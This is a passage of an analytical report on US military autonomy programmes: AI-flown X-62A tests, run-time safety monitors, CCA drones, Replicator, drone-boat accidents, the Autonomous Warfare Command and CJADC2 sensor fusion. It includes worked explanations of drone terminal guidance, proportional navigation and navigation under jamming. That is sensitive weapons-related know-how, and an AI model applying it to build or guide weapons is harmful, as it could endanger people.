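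### Missiles, heat sensors and more F-16s

In 2025 the X-62A was still being tested under easy conditions. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, listed what the tests lacked: real sensors, contested environments, uncooperative adversaries, and any mission other than air-to-air combat. An agent given the opponent's exact position through a data feed does not have to find the opponent.

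In late 2025 the test pilot school and Skunk Works, Lockheed Martin's advanced development division, flew a test series called Have Remy. Pilots received a simulated warning of a surface-to-air missile, and the AI carried out an evasive manoeuvre without pilot input, according to Defense One (2026). The Aviationist reports that the series included more than 100 test points (individual planned measurements). The team also tested algorithms that monitor how closely an agent's behaviour in the air matches its behaviour in simulation. This could warn engineers of a simulator error before it causes an accident.

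In April 2026, an agent flying the X-62A used real sensor data to steer towards a live T-38, a training jet. The data came from an infrared pod, which detects the heat of other aircraft. The agent flew 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). The company calls the intercepts successful but gives no number of failed attempts and no measure of accuracy. The tests filled the first gap on the 2025 list for one type of sensor, but a training jet in a planned test is very different from an enemy that jams, hides or uses decoys. The next sensor is a radar, according to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*.

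The Air Force is also fitting out more aircraft for this work under a programme called VENOM. Modified F-16s began flying at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida in June 2026, and about a month later an agent controlled one in the air, with a pilot in the cockpit to monitor it (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s*).

### Run-time assurance

Testers cannot try every situation that a learned controller may encounter, and they cannot predict its behaviour from its parameters. Run-time assurance avoids the need to verify the controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs and Mote, 2021) describes its usual parts as a monitor, which checks the aircraft's state and the controller's commands, and a backup controller, which replaces or modifies a command when necessary. Engineers can verify the monitor and the backup because both are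 much simpler than the learned controller.

A dive towards a minimum height shows how it works. The aircraft is diving at 45 degrees and 250 metres per second, and it must stay above 1,500 metres. The backup levels the wings and pulls up. This takes one second to begin and then gives an upward acceleration of 40 metres per second squared, about four times gravity. The height it needs is

v t sin δ + (v²/a)(1 − cos δ)

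where v is the speed, t the delay, δ the dive angle and a the acceleration. With these numbers the aircraft loses 177 metres during the delay and 458 metres in the pull-up, or about 634 metres before rounding.

The learned controller proposes a command ten times a second. The monitor predicts where that command would put the aircraft a tenth of a second later and calculates whether the backup could still recover from there. If it could, the monitor allows the command.

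| Height now | Height after the proposed command | Lowest point if the backup starts then | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,178 m | 2,160 m | 1,526 m | Command accepted |
| 2,160 m | 2,142 m | 1,508 m | Command accepted |
| 2,142 m | 2,125 m | 1,490 m | Backup takes over at 2,142 m |

At 2,142 metres the backup can still level out at 1,508, because the monitor confirmed this one step earlier. The same reasoning applies at every step, so if the aircraft starts in a recoverable state and the monitor accepts only commands that lead to another recoverable state, the aircraft never goes below the limit, however bad the learned controller's commands are.

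Load limits are simpler, since the monitor can often just reduce an excessive command to the permitted maximum. Separation from another aircraft is harder because the monitor has to allow for what the other pilot might do. If it allows for every possible turn, it will interrupt most dogfights long before there is any real danger, but if it assumes that the other aircraft will fly straight, it may act too late. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes this as a trade-off between safety and efficiency. In *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) write that existing designs are known to be too conservative and can, in principle, still allow safety violations. Their method, which they tried on aircraft models rather than real aircraft, let the experimental controller fly more of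 the time while keeping the safety guarantee.

That guarantee also depends on the monitor having an accurate model of the aircraft and a correct altitude reading. If the jet in the example is heavier than the model assumes, and its pull-up reaches only 30 metres per second squared, it will bottom out at about 1,355 metres, which is 145 metres below the limit, even though every calculation followed the rules.

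The method has a long service record in preventing collisions with the ground. Since late 2014, F-16s have carried an automatic system that takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot has not reacted. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® AI and Autonomy* credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Humans were flying in those cases, but the system does not depend on whether a person or a neural network is flying.

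The X-62A's "safety trip" system also let the team fly an agent, update it and fly it again within hours without airworthiness problems, according to an official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory. In April 2026 the test pilot school tested stronger rules to keep agents within limits that users set. These measures do not amount to certification, and in 2024 the school's commandant, James Valpiani, told reporters that there was no route to flight certification for an aircraft under machine-learned control.

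The protection covers only the limits engineers have written down. An agent can stay within all of them and still run out of fuel over enemy territory, leave the crewed fighter undefended, or fly into an ambush. The monitor would also allow an intercept of a friendly aircraft if the flying stayed within those limits. The Patriot errors of 2003 were of this kind, as the interceptors flew properly but the identification was wrong.

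### Two prototypes and a crash

Kendall said that ACE's success contributed to the decision to go ahead with the Collaborative Combat Aircraft. In 2024 the Air Force chose Anduril and the drone maker General Atomics to build prototypes. General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025 and Anduril's YFQ-44A in October, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts* (2026).

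The aircraft have two separate layers of software. Flight software, which includes the autopilot, does the basic flying. Mission autonomy software, sometimes called the "AI pilot", turns a human operator's general directions into manoeuvres for the flight software to carry out. Shield AI and Collins Aerospace are developers of the mission software, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash*.

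The term "AI pilot" may overstate what current CCAs do. In February 2026 The Aviationist wrote that they would probably taxi, take off, patrol between set points, return and land autonomously, and it expected later generations to take on tasks such as missile evasion. The X-62A's dogfights are therefore poor evidence of what a CCA can do today.

The two layers communicate through a government-owned interface, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA). Every supplier must comply with it, so the Air Force can put one company's mission software on another company's aircraft and replace it later. Compliance doesn't by itself make a transfer safe, because software tuned to one aircraft's turning performance and fuel use may make poor choices on another. Separating the layers reduces this problem, because the mission software can command a turn and flight software built for that airframe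 can handle the details.

On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an autopilot miscalculation of the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The fault was in the basic flight layer, which the mission software relies on. The brief public explanation does not specify whether the autopilot received wrong figures or calculated them wrongly, or why ground tests missed the problem. Comparing the autopilot's figures with those of a weighed aircraft might have revealed the error before take-off.

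The company changed the software, the Air Force's technical authorities approved the fix, and flights had resumed by 21 May. Timothy Helfrich, the colonel in charge of the Air Force's fighter programmes, presented the accident as part of a strategy of "failing forward", which accepts risk in testing to avoid it in operations. Because nobody is aboard, this is reasonable, provided the tests cover the conditions in which the aircraft will fight. In early April, ordinary airmen, rather than engineers or test pilots, had flown the YFQ-44A on several sorties from Edwards to practise deploying and supporting it.

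### Production before the choice of software

On 17 June 2026, four months ahead of schedule, the Air Force awarded production contracts for both designs, now called the FQ-42 and FQ-44. It planned to buy more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and eventually about 1,000, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. Trevithick (2026) reported in *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* that by September the plan had grown to at least 500 by 2032. The first aircraft from Anduril's Ohio factory had left the production line by the end of July.

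The mission software is less far along than the aircraft. Six companies hold contracts to supply it, and three of them (Anduril, Collins and Shield AI) are competing in two six-month phases. The Air Force intends to choose a main supplier by summer 2027, a year after it ordered the aircraft. It will pay the full licence fee only if operators find the software's combat capability useful. This gives suppliers a reason to listen to operators, but operators may be slow to notice a dangerous fault that appears once in a thousand flights.

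Both prototypes have fired an AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile. *YFQ-44A CCA Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM for the First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the Air Force announced the YFQ-44A's first shot in July 2026. The YFQ-42A followed in November, firing from an internal weapons bay over the China Lake range in California.

The Air Force calls these aircraft "semi-autonomous". In the Pentagon's weapons directive, that term means that an operator selects the targets, but the Air Force also uses it more loosely for how the aircraft fly, so the label alone doesn't establish who authorises a shot. According to the Air Force, the YFQ-42A's earlier flights with inert missiles checked that the aircraft carried out "operator commands" precisely (Rogoway, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*), which suggests that a person orders the launch. Software that chose its own targets would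 need separate approval under the directive.

A pilot who gives that order from another fighter has less information than the X-62A's safety pilots, who sat in the aircraft and could see the opponent. The target may be visible only to the drone's sensors, and the pilot must also fly their own jet. The November shot did not test the pilot's judgement, because the YFQ-42A fired at a digital target (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA*).

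## Cheap drones in large numbers: Replicator and the Autonomous Warfare Command

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then the US deputy defence secretary, announced Replicator, a plan to give American forces thousands of autonomous drones within two years. *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) reports that she wanted systems that were "small, smart, cheap, and many". The Pentagon calls such drones "attritable", meaning that commanders can accept losing many of them. The plan is a response to China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026). Many cheap drones would spread American combat power out and make it harder to destroy, and they might also force an enemy to use up interceptors that cost more than the drones.

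### Hundreds by the deadline

A year into the programme, the Department of Defense's *DOD Innovation Fact Sheet* (2024) described Replicator as on track to deliver "multiple thousands" of systems by August 2025. Only hundreds had arrived by then, and the exact number is classified. T.S. Allen, who ran the first part of Replicator until mid-2025, said the team had supplied hundreds of drones and had thousands more on contract, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD touts 'successful transition' for Replicator initiative* (2025). *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline* (Maher, 2025) reports that Allen nevertheless considered the goal on track. His view is defensible if orders count as success, but the original promise was to field the drones. Supporters told The Washington Times (2025) that Replicator's more important result was to change how the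 Pentagon buys.

Officials have confirmed only some of the systems. The list includes the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it dives into a target); Anduril's Altius-600; Anduril's Ghost-X, a small uncrewed helicopter; uncrewed boats; and, reportedly, an Anduril underwater vehicle.

The Pentagon has said little about how much these machines do by themselves, but none of the publicly listed systems needs to choose its own targets. In 2023 Missy Cummings, a roboticist and former Navy fighter pilot, told Bajak that the Pentagon had "no AI running around on its own". Replicator's software was its more ambitious part. The Pentagon picked seven companies to supply programs for autonomy and control, and one official expected the second batch of purchases to focus on getting different drones to work together.

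### Flying without satellites

Satellite navigation signals are weak when they reach the ground, so a jammer can easily drown them out. A drone that loses them can estimate its position by using its accelerometers, which measure changes in speed, to calculate how far it has moved. Small errors grow quickly, because a constant error b in the measured acceleration produces a position error of ½bt² after t seconds. A 10-kilometre flight at 25 metres per second takes 400 seconds, so an error of only 0.01 metres per second squared puts the drone 800 metres off.

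A downward-pointing camera reduces the problem. The software measures how fast the ground moves through the picture and multiplies that by the drone's height to get its speed. If the height is 5 per cent wrong, so is the speed, and the drone is 500 metres off after 10 kilometres. To do better, the software has to compare the picture with a stored map. If it recognises a road junction every 2 kilometres, it can reset the error each time, and the drone will never be more than about 100 metres off. But open water, fresh snow and heavily shelled ground have few landmarks. A false match is worse than no match, because the software then treats a wrong position as correct and steers the drone to the wrong place.

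### Locking on to a target

Many small attack drones are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies by watching live video. The pilot often loses the picture near the target, where the drone drops low and comes close to enemy jammers. Some makers replace the radio with a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone. The Shrike 10 Fiber, an attack drone that the Pentagon tested in early 2026, trails up to 20 kilometres of cable. With another version, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase 1*, the pilot marks a target up to a kilometre away, and a tracking camera then guides the drone to it even if jamming cuts the link.

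This kind of terminal guidance needs no understanding of what the target is. The software stores the appearance of the patch of video that the pilot marked and looks for the best match in each new frame. It then steers, commonly by a rule called proportional navigation:

a = N V ω

Here a is the sideways acceleration, V the speed at which the drone closes on the target, ω the rate at which the direction to the target is turning, and N a constant, usually between 3 and 5. If the direction isn't turning, the drone and target are on a collision course and the drone doesn't need to correct. If the direction turns at 0.1 radians per second while the drone closes at 25 metres per second, then with N = 3 the drone accelerates sideways at 7.5 metres per second squared, about three-quarters of the acceleration due to gravity.

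The tracker can lose its target behind smoke or trees, or switch to a similar object nearby. Some drones add automatic target recognition, which can find the target again but can also pick the wrong vehicle. Travis Metz, who managed the Pentagon's Drone Dominance programme for buying small attack drones, told senators that some entrants in its first competition used recognition for the last 100 metres (Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the American Small Drone Industrial Base* (2026)).

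The distance determines how long the drone flies without anyone being able to call it back. At 25 metres per second, 100 metres takes four seconds and a kilometre takes forty, which is enough time for a bus to come round the corner. Metz also assured the committee that operators are "on the loop" all the time, which implies that they can stop an attack. With terminal guidance, a person has chosen the target, but the guidance is most useful when the link is down and that person can't stop the attack.

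### One operator, many vehicles

The Navy's Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), a 16-foot drone boat built by BlackSea Technologies, uses the simplest forms of shared control. Defense News (2026) reports that operators can run the boats singly or as a swarm, and can either drive them or give them a radar target to follow. In a more advanced system, the operator sets a goal, such as searching a stretch of coast. The software divides the area among the vehicles, and each vehicle steers itself and avoids its neighbours. To do this, the vehicles have to exchange positions over a network that an enemy will try to jam. The Congressional Research Service judges that true swarming probably still needs advances in AI, networking or both.

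Human attention also limits how many drones one person can supervise. Suppose an operator supervises 20 attack drones and needs 15 seconds to check each target. The checks take five minutes in total, which is manageable if the drones arrive over the course of an hour, but if they all arrive within the same minute, the operator has only three seconds for each. The main tactical attraction of a swarm is that drones arriving together overwhelm the defender, but this also leaves the supervisor too little time to check each target.

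### Drone boats off California

In May 2025 the Navy tried to launch about 30 drone boats running Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software. The boats rejected their inputs and automatically went idle, and crews spent the night towing them to shore. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* puts the number of idled boats at more than a dozen. Although idling is sensible when a single boat malfunctions, a group of idle boats is a hazard to everyone else in the exercise. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, a hostile blog post that draws on reporting by The Wall Street Journal, says four sailors wrote unusually sharp warnings in the follow-up report. Anduril blames a software fault, which it says it fixed before testing resumed.

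On 23 June a support boat was towing a drone boat out of Channel Islands Harbor when the drone's engine started. The drone accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. The Navy's preliminary finding, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, was that the drone had received an "inadvertent command". A spokesperson did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical fault had sent it. Reuters identified the drone as a BlackSea vessel in its August 2025 investigation of the trials.

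In the third accident, in July, one drone boat stalled, and a second hit it at speed while officials were trying to fix the software. The Maritime Executive (2025) describes a video in which the moving boat strikes a wave, rides up and passes over the other's foredeck. BlackSea built one of the boats and its competitor Saronic built the other. The Navy and both companies declined to comment.

A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that the June and July accidents both resulted from a mix of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The boats used one company's control system and another's autonomy program, which must interpret every message the same way, so the breakdowns were not necessarily radio failures. After the July collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial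 technology, indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the autonomy suppliers. L3Harris said it "stands behind the safety, integrity and capability" of its product.

| Accident | Software | Communications | Operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| May, boats idle | Fault acknowledged by Anduril | No public evidence | No public evidence |
| June, support boat capsizes | Contributed | Onboard and external systems, in at least one of the two accidents | Contributed; the source of the command is not public |
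| July, collision | Stall and other failures | As for June | Contributed |

The only evidence for the last two rows is one anonymous source, so the division is provisional, but it suggests that better autonomy software alone would not have been enough. A physical switch that disconnects the engine during towing would have prevented the June accident, whether a person or software sent the command. A rule that every boat stops when one stalls might have prevented the July collision.

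By late March 2026, GARC drone boats had logged more than 450 hours in the war with Iran (SOFX, 2026, *U.S. Deploys Uncrewed Drone Boats for Patrols in Iran Conflict, Pentagon Confirms*). In June a Navy sea drone picked up the two-person crew of an Army helicopter that Iran had shot down off Oman (Walsh, 2026, *The Navy is spending billions to develop a new tool*). In July a GARC struck a retired warship in its first live-fire test, days after the US military first acknowledged using attack drone boats in combat (Newdick, 2026, *Navy’s GARC Kamikaze Drone Boat Blew A Hole In Ex-USS Peleliu*). These are useful achievements, but hours on patrol are weak evidence of reliability without a count of breakdowns.

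### Crashes on land and Anduril's defence

Anduril's aircraft have also failed in tests. In January 2025 a Ghost X spun out of control and crashed near soldiers during an exercise at Hohenfels in Germany. The company blamed a rotor malfunction, which it says it has repaired. In August an Anduril interceptor drone crashed in Oregon and started a 22-acre fire. In November an Altius fell 8,000 feet to the ground at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, and a second one spiralled down soon afterwards in a separate test, according to an Air Force summary that Reuters obtained (*U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*).

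Anduril answered that "we do fail … a lot", and that critics had picked a handful of accidents out of thousands of tests a year. Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* summarises the company's case that thirteen Army units flew Ghost X for more than 1,200 hours in a year, and that one brigade with the drone performed "300 percent more effectively" against the opposing force than units without it. The 300 percent figure is hard to interpret without knowing what the Army measured. But Anduril's general point about failure is fair, since a company that never crashed a cheap drone in testing would probably be testing too gently. Mid Bay News reports that Army officials at the German exercise also thought Ghost X performed well overall, although it needed better power management in extreme cold.

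### Jamming in Ukraine

Ukraine's security service stopped using Anduril's Altius drones in 2024 because they often lost their links under Russian jamming and missed their targets, according to razomua.media's *Ukraine Rejects Anduril Drones Over Technical Problems*. Anduril says its drones hit a significant number of Russian targets, but acknowledges that Altius and Ghost struggled early in the war, when jamming left many drones of all makes with hit rates of only 10 to 15 per cent. The company then redesigned Ghost, and says the new version later met performance standards in Ukraine and in US jamming tests.

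Cheap drones are expensive to use if few of them hit. The cost of one hit is the price of the drone divided by the hit rate, so if a drone costs $5,000 and 15 per cent hit, each hit costs about $33,000. Terminal guidance can lower that cost. In a hypothetical case, pilots get 60 per cent of their drones to within a kilometre of the target, and the link survives the last kilometre a quarter of the time. This gives a hit rate of 15 per cent. If a tracker guides the drones over the last kilometre instead, and holds the target 70 per cent of the time, the hit rate rises to 42 per cent and the cost per hit falls to about $12,000, before adding the price of the tracker. The tracker would be worth buying even if it more than doubled the price of the drone, although it would not help the 40 per cent of drones that never get within a kilometre of the target.

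A Ukrainian developer has practical reasons not to let the drone choose the target. Both armies use Soviet-designed tanks and the same civilian pickup trucks, so software that correctly recognises a tank may still not distinguish friendly from enemy ones. Wrecks and decoys are common near the front. As with Patriot, many alarms would be false where real targets are rare, and some would mark the developer's own side as targets. The benefit is also small as long as a pilot can see the target from a kilometre away and mark it before the video cuts out. The case for letting the drone choose is stronger for long-range drones, or if jamming cuts the link before anyone can pick a target.

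Ukraine's other advantage is that it builds and redesigns drones quickly. By Metz's figures, it built about 4.5 million in 2025, at prices from about $500 to a few thousand dollars. Senator Jeanne Shaheen, who visited Odesa shortly before the March hearing, heard there that manufacturers revise their designs every two weeks.

### From Replicator to a new command

The Pentagon dissolved Replicator in late 2025 and moved its work into a new body, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) (Defense One, 2026). The administration requested up to $54.6 billion for DAWG for the 2027 fiscal year, compared with $225.9 million the year before, a rise of more than 24,000 per cent (DefenseScoop, 2026). The comparison is somewhat misleading because the request probably includes money that other budgets held before. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose, which puts the request at $53.6 billion, that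 it covers all uncrewed efforts, including training and maintenance. Most of the money depends on a reconciliation bill, a budget bill that the Senate can pass by a simple majority (Breaking Defense, 2026).

Drone Dominance is a separate $1.1 billion effort for small drones. Its first competition, Gauntlet I, took place at Fort Benning in Georgia in early 2026. About 100 service members tried drones from 25 companies over 14 days, with two hours of training on each. They scored each drone on missions, such as flying 10 kilometres to hit a target, and on whether they would take it to war. The Pentagon planned to buy 30,000 attack drones from the winners for about $150 million, according to DefenseScoop (2026). Metz promised that the second round, in August, would jam both satellite navigation and radio links while the Pentagon's counter-drone task force tried to bring down every drone.

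On 30 September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring these scattered efforts together. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command, a headquarters that directs forces from all the services (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill had included a similar four-star command in June (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*). Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities", meaning powers, such as buying equipment, that normally belong to the Army, Navy or Air Force. He said, "We will fuse procurement with operations at scale" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*).

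A temporary team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare the command. Owen West, on leave as director of the Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief, lead the team. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the schedule they issued on 30 November.

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send guidance to the forces and direct the services on careers in robotics |
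| 31 December 2026 | Confer with Congress on the powers the command needs |
| 7 January 2027 | Send the president a nominee for commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Reach initial operational capability |

A new combatant command needs legislation. If Congress does not act, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo, and this might allow a weaker version of the command to start work. The start-up money also depends on a reconciliation bill, and its passage is in doubt (Myers, 2026, *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command*).

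### How much testing a cheap drone needs

*Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the project's leaders intend to measure success by how quickly solutions to battlefield problems are fielded. There is a good case for this, because a drone that spends five years in testing will meet jammers that did not exist when the tests began, and nobody is aboard to die if it crashes. The Gauntlet also lets ordinary users try equipment before the Pentagon buys it, whereas Patriot's developers left most user testing until the design was hard to change. Metz expects training to use up hundreds of thousands of drones a year. If units recorded every failure, engineers would learn about faults too rare to appear in a two-week competition.

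An attritable drone is one its owner can accept losing, but its failures can also endanger people, such as the captain in Channel Islands Harbor or a friendly soldier whom a tracker mistakes for the target.

Large numbers also give less protection than they seem to, because drones of the same type can fail together. If each of 30 boats has a 5 per cent chance of failing on a given night, independently of the others, the chance that half or more fail is about two in a trillion. But if all 30 run the same faulty software, one fault can stop the whole group, as happened in May 2025. An enemy who finds a way to jam one drone can also use it against every other drone of that type. Buying several designs helps, provided they don't share an autonomy program.

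Rapid updates also make the drones' reliability harder to test. Metz said that companies may retrain the models in their drones nightly or weekly. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a dangerous error occurs on fewer than 1 flight in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 flights in a row without one, and strictly speaking they have to start again whenever the model changes. No company could fly that many every week, so testers would have to rely on simulation and on replaying old video through each new version. These methods will catch only the kinds of error that somebody has thought to include.

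The amount of testing done before fielding should depend on the harm a fault could cause. Forces can reasonably discover in the field that a battery dies in the cold or that a tracker loses one target in three. Faults that could send a drone at the wrong people or stop a whole fleet need tests before fielding. They also call for limits that stay fixed when the model changes, such as a separate run-time monitor that keeps each vehicle inside its assigned area. Someone outside the programme must be able to check these tests and limits. Members of Congress complained that they struggled to get information about Replicator while it was spending hundreds of millions of dollars. The new command would both buy the drones and prepare forces to fight with them, so the people under pressure to field a system quickly would also have a large say in whether it was ready.

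## Joining the services' sensor data: CJADC2 and the Army's Next Generation Command and Control

In American operations centres, analysts often read drone reports and other data from many systems on many screens, then type it into another system by hand, a practice nicknamed "swivel chair" analysis. Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2) is the Pentagon's concept for replacing this work with systems that exchange data directly. "Joint" means that the US services work together, "combined" means that allies take part, and the domains are land, sea, air, space and cyberspace.

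According to GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025), analysts have to retype data partly because the systems store it in different formats and at different classification levels. Retyping is slow, and one wrong digit in a grid reference can misplace a target by ten kilometres. Analytical software is also of little use when data sits in separate systems. But analysts who retype data also notice when two screens show the same aircraft, or when one of them must be wrong, and an automated network has to make the same checks.

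### A concept without a programme

DoD set out its goals for CJADC2 in 2019 and formed a team the next year to coordinate it. It originally aimed to connect "every sensor-to-every shooter". A senior Air Force official told GAO that people now largely see this idea as unrealistic and unhelpful. Later briefings describe CJADC2 as a warfighting function or as an "art and science of decision-making". They also stress that it is not a program of record, which would have its own approved budget line, schedule and performance targets.

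The radars, radios, aircraft and ships that CJADC2 would connect already belong to hundreds of separate programmes, and no single office could replace them all. DoD therefore wants the concept to guide how the services upgrade their existing systems and what they buy next. It requested more than $1.4 billion for CJADC2 activities for fiscal year 2025.

Nobody can test CJADC2 as a whole or establish when it is finished. In February 2024, *Pentagon achieves ‘minimum viable’ version of CJADC2, Hicks says* (Demarest, 2024) reported that Kathleen Hicks, who had also announced Replicator, said a first usable version existed. DoD completed its main list of what CJADC2 systems should be able to do only eight months later. The list has twelve functions, including continuously tracking targets, generating and choosing courses of action, and sharing data smoothly with allies.

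### From the radar to the commander's screen

Suppose an Army radar on land and a Navy radar on a ship both track an aircraft flying at 250 metres per second, and an air defence commander elsewhere needs a single picture of it. The data has to pass through six steps, and an error in any of them can spoil the picture.

The first is transport: radios, cables and satellites carry the reports. Terrain, distance and jamming delay them, and in four seconds the aircraft moves a kilometre. If the report includes an accurate time and a velocity, the receiving computer can move the aircraft's symbol forward to its expected current position. This works well in straight flight. But if the aircraft has just begun a turn with a sideways acceleration of 20 metres per second squared, about twice gravity, it will be some 160 metres from the predicted position after four seconds.

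Both computers must also interpret the message in the same way. An altitude of "3,000" is about two kilometres higher in metres than in feet. Engineers can write a translator for each pair of systems, but 200 systems form 19,900 pairs. With a common data standard, each system needs only one connection. The real saving is smaller because not every pair needs to exchange data, but GAO puts the number of critical systems that DoD would have to link in the hundreds. Many of them have proprietary interfaces, which restrict the government's ability to connect other software. DoD's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office told GAO that its work with vendors on better interfaces had been successful.

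A common standard carries only the information it has fields for. The likely size of the position error and the sensor that made the original observation both matter later in the chain, but if the standard has no field for one of them, the receiving software has to use an assumed value.

The older way to control who sees the data is to secure the boundary of each network, so partners with different permissions need different networks. In the newer approach, data-centric security, each piece of data has a tag, and software checks the tag against the identity of whoever requests the data. The Army radar's report might be tagged as visible to Australian officers, while the ship's report is marked NOFORN, which bars all foreign nationals. A track that combines the two would normally take the stricter marking, so an Australian officer would not see the aircraft at all unless the software also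 kept a version based on the Army radar alone.

Next, the software has to determine whether the two reports describe the same object. Suppose the Army radar's typical position error is 100 metres and the ship's is 200 metres (one standard deviation, measured along one direction). If both are tracking the same aircraft, the typical gap between their reports is √(100² + 200²), or 224 metres. A common rule accepts a match when the gap is less than three times that, about 670 metres. If the errors follow a normal distribution, this rule rejects only about 3 true matches in 1,000. But it also matches two different aircraft flying 300 metres apart, so the software usually compares speed, heading and identity too.

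Commanders see the fused data on a shared map called the common operating picture, whose symbols can hide weaknesses in the data. A track based on one radar may look the same as a track based on five. A track last updated two minutes ago may be 30 kilometres from the aircraft. A display that shows each track's age, likely error and original sources gives commanders some chance of noticing these problems.

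### How fusion helps, and how it misleads

The standard way to fuse two independent reports is to weight each by 1/σ², where σ is its typical error. In the example the Army radar gets four-fifths of the weight and the ship's radar one-fifth. If the ship places the aircraft 300 metres east of where the Army radar does, the fused position is 60 metres east of the Army's. The typical error of the result is

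σ = 1 ÷ √(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²) = 1 ÷ √(1/100² + 1/200²) ≈ 89 metres

The second radar therefore improves accuracy by about 11 per cent, which is modest but real, provided that the two errors are independent.

Now suppose the ship's radar never detected the aircraft, and the ship's command system instead received the Army radar's report over a data link and passed it on under a new track number. The fusion software treats the two reports as independent, each with a typical error of 100 metres, and calculates a combined error of 1 ÷ √(1/100² + 1/100²), or 71 metres. But averaging two copies of the same position gives the same position, so the true typical error is still 100 metres.

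| Reports that the software fuses | Error it calculates | True error |
|---|---|---|
| Army radar only | 100 m | 100 m |
| Army radar and an independent ship's radar | 89 m | 89 m |
| Army radar and one relayed copy | 71 m | 100 m |
| Army radar and nine relayed copies | 32 m | 100 m |

Understating a track's error also makes the software worse at matching new reports to that track. In the last row, suppose a third radar with a typical error of 50 metres picks up the aircraft. The software accepts the radar's report as a match if it falls within about 177 metres of the existing track. Because the track is much less accurate than the software calculates, about 11 per cent of the radar's reports of this aircraft will fall outside that distance, compared with 0.3 per cent if the stated error were right. Each rejected report may start a second track for the same aircraft.

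The effect on identity may be more dangerous. If hostile and friendly aircraft are equally likely, and a sensor that is right 80 per cent of the time reports "hostile", the chance that the aircraft is hostile is 80 per cent. If a second, independent sensor of the same quality agrees, the chance rises to 94 per cent. If the second report is a copy of the first, the chance is still 80 per cent, but the software may calculate 94 per cent, and an officer looking for confirmation before firing would see false confirmation on the screen.

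Engineers can prevent this by attaching the original sensor and time to every report, so that the receiver can discard duplicates. This is harder when an intermediate system fuses several reports and passes on only the result, because the receiver can't tell which of the original reports it has already counted. A more cautious method, covariance intersection, assumes that the reports may share errors. In this simple example, its error estimate would never fall below 100 metres. When the second radar really is independent, the result is 11 metres less accurate than it could be, which seems a small loss for avoiding false confidence.

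A misaligned sensor causes the opposite mistake, and the commander sees two aircraft where there is one. If the crew has set up the ship's radar with a one-degree heading error, every object it detects appears displaced to one side by about 1.7 per cent of its distance. At 20 kilometres the displacement is 350 metres, so the software still matches the two reports, but the error shifts the fused position sideways. At 60 kilometres it is over a kilometre, which exceeds the 670-metre limit, and the software shows two aircraft. Longer observation doesn't help, because the error is the same every time. As an aircraft flies away from the ship, its track will typically split in two about 38 kilometres away.

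If the aircraft is friendly, its coded identification reply may attach to only one of the two tracks. In 2003, Patriot used a missing reply as one of its criteria for classifying a target as hostile. Raising the 670-metre limit would rejoin the two tracks, but it would also merge the tracks of separate aircraft. It is better to have both radars observe an aircraft whose position is known from its own satellite navigation, then calculate the ship's error and subtract it. Somebody has to repeat this alignment whenever a crew moves or repairs a sensor, and tests that use data from a correctly aligned radar won't show that it was missed.

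### Many projects and no common measure

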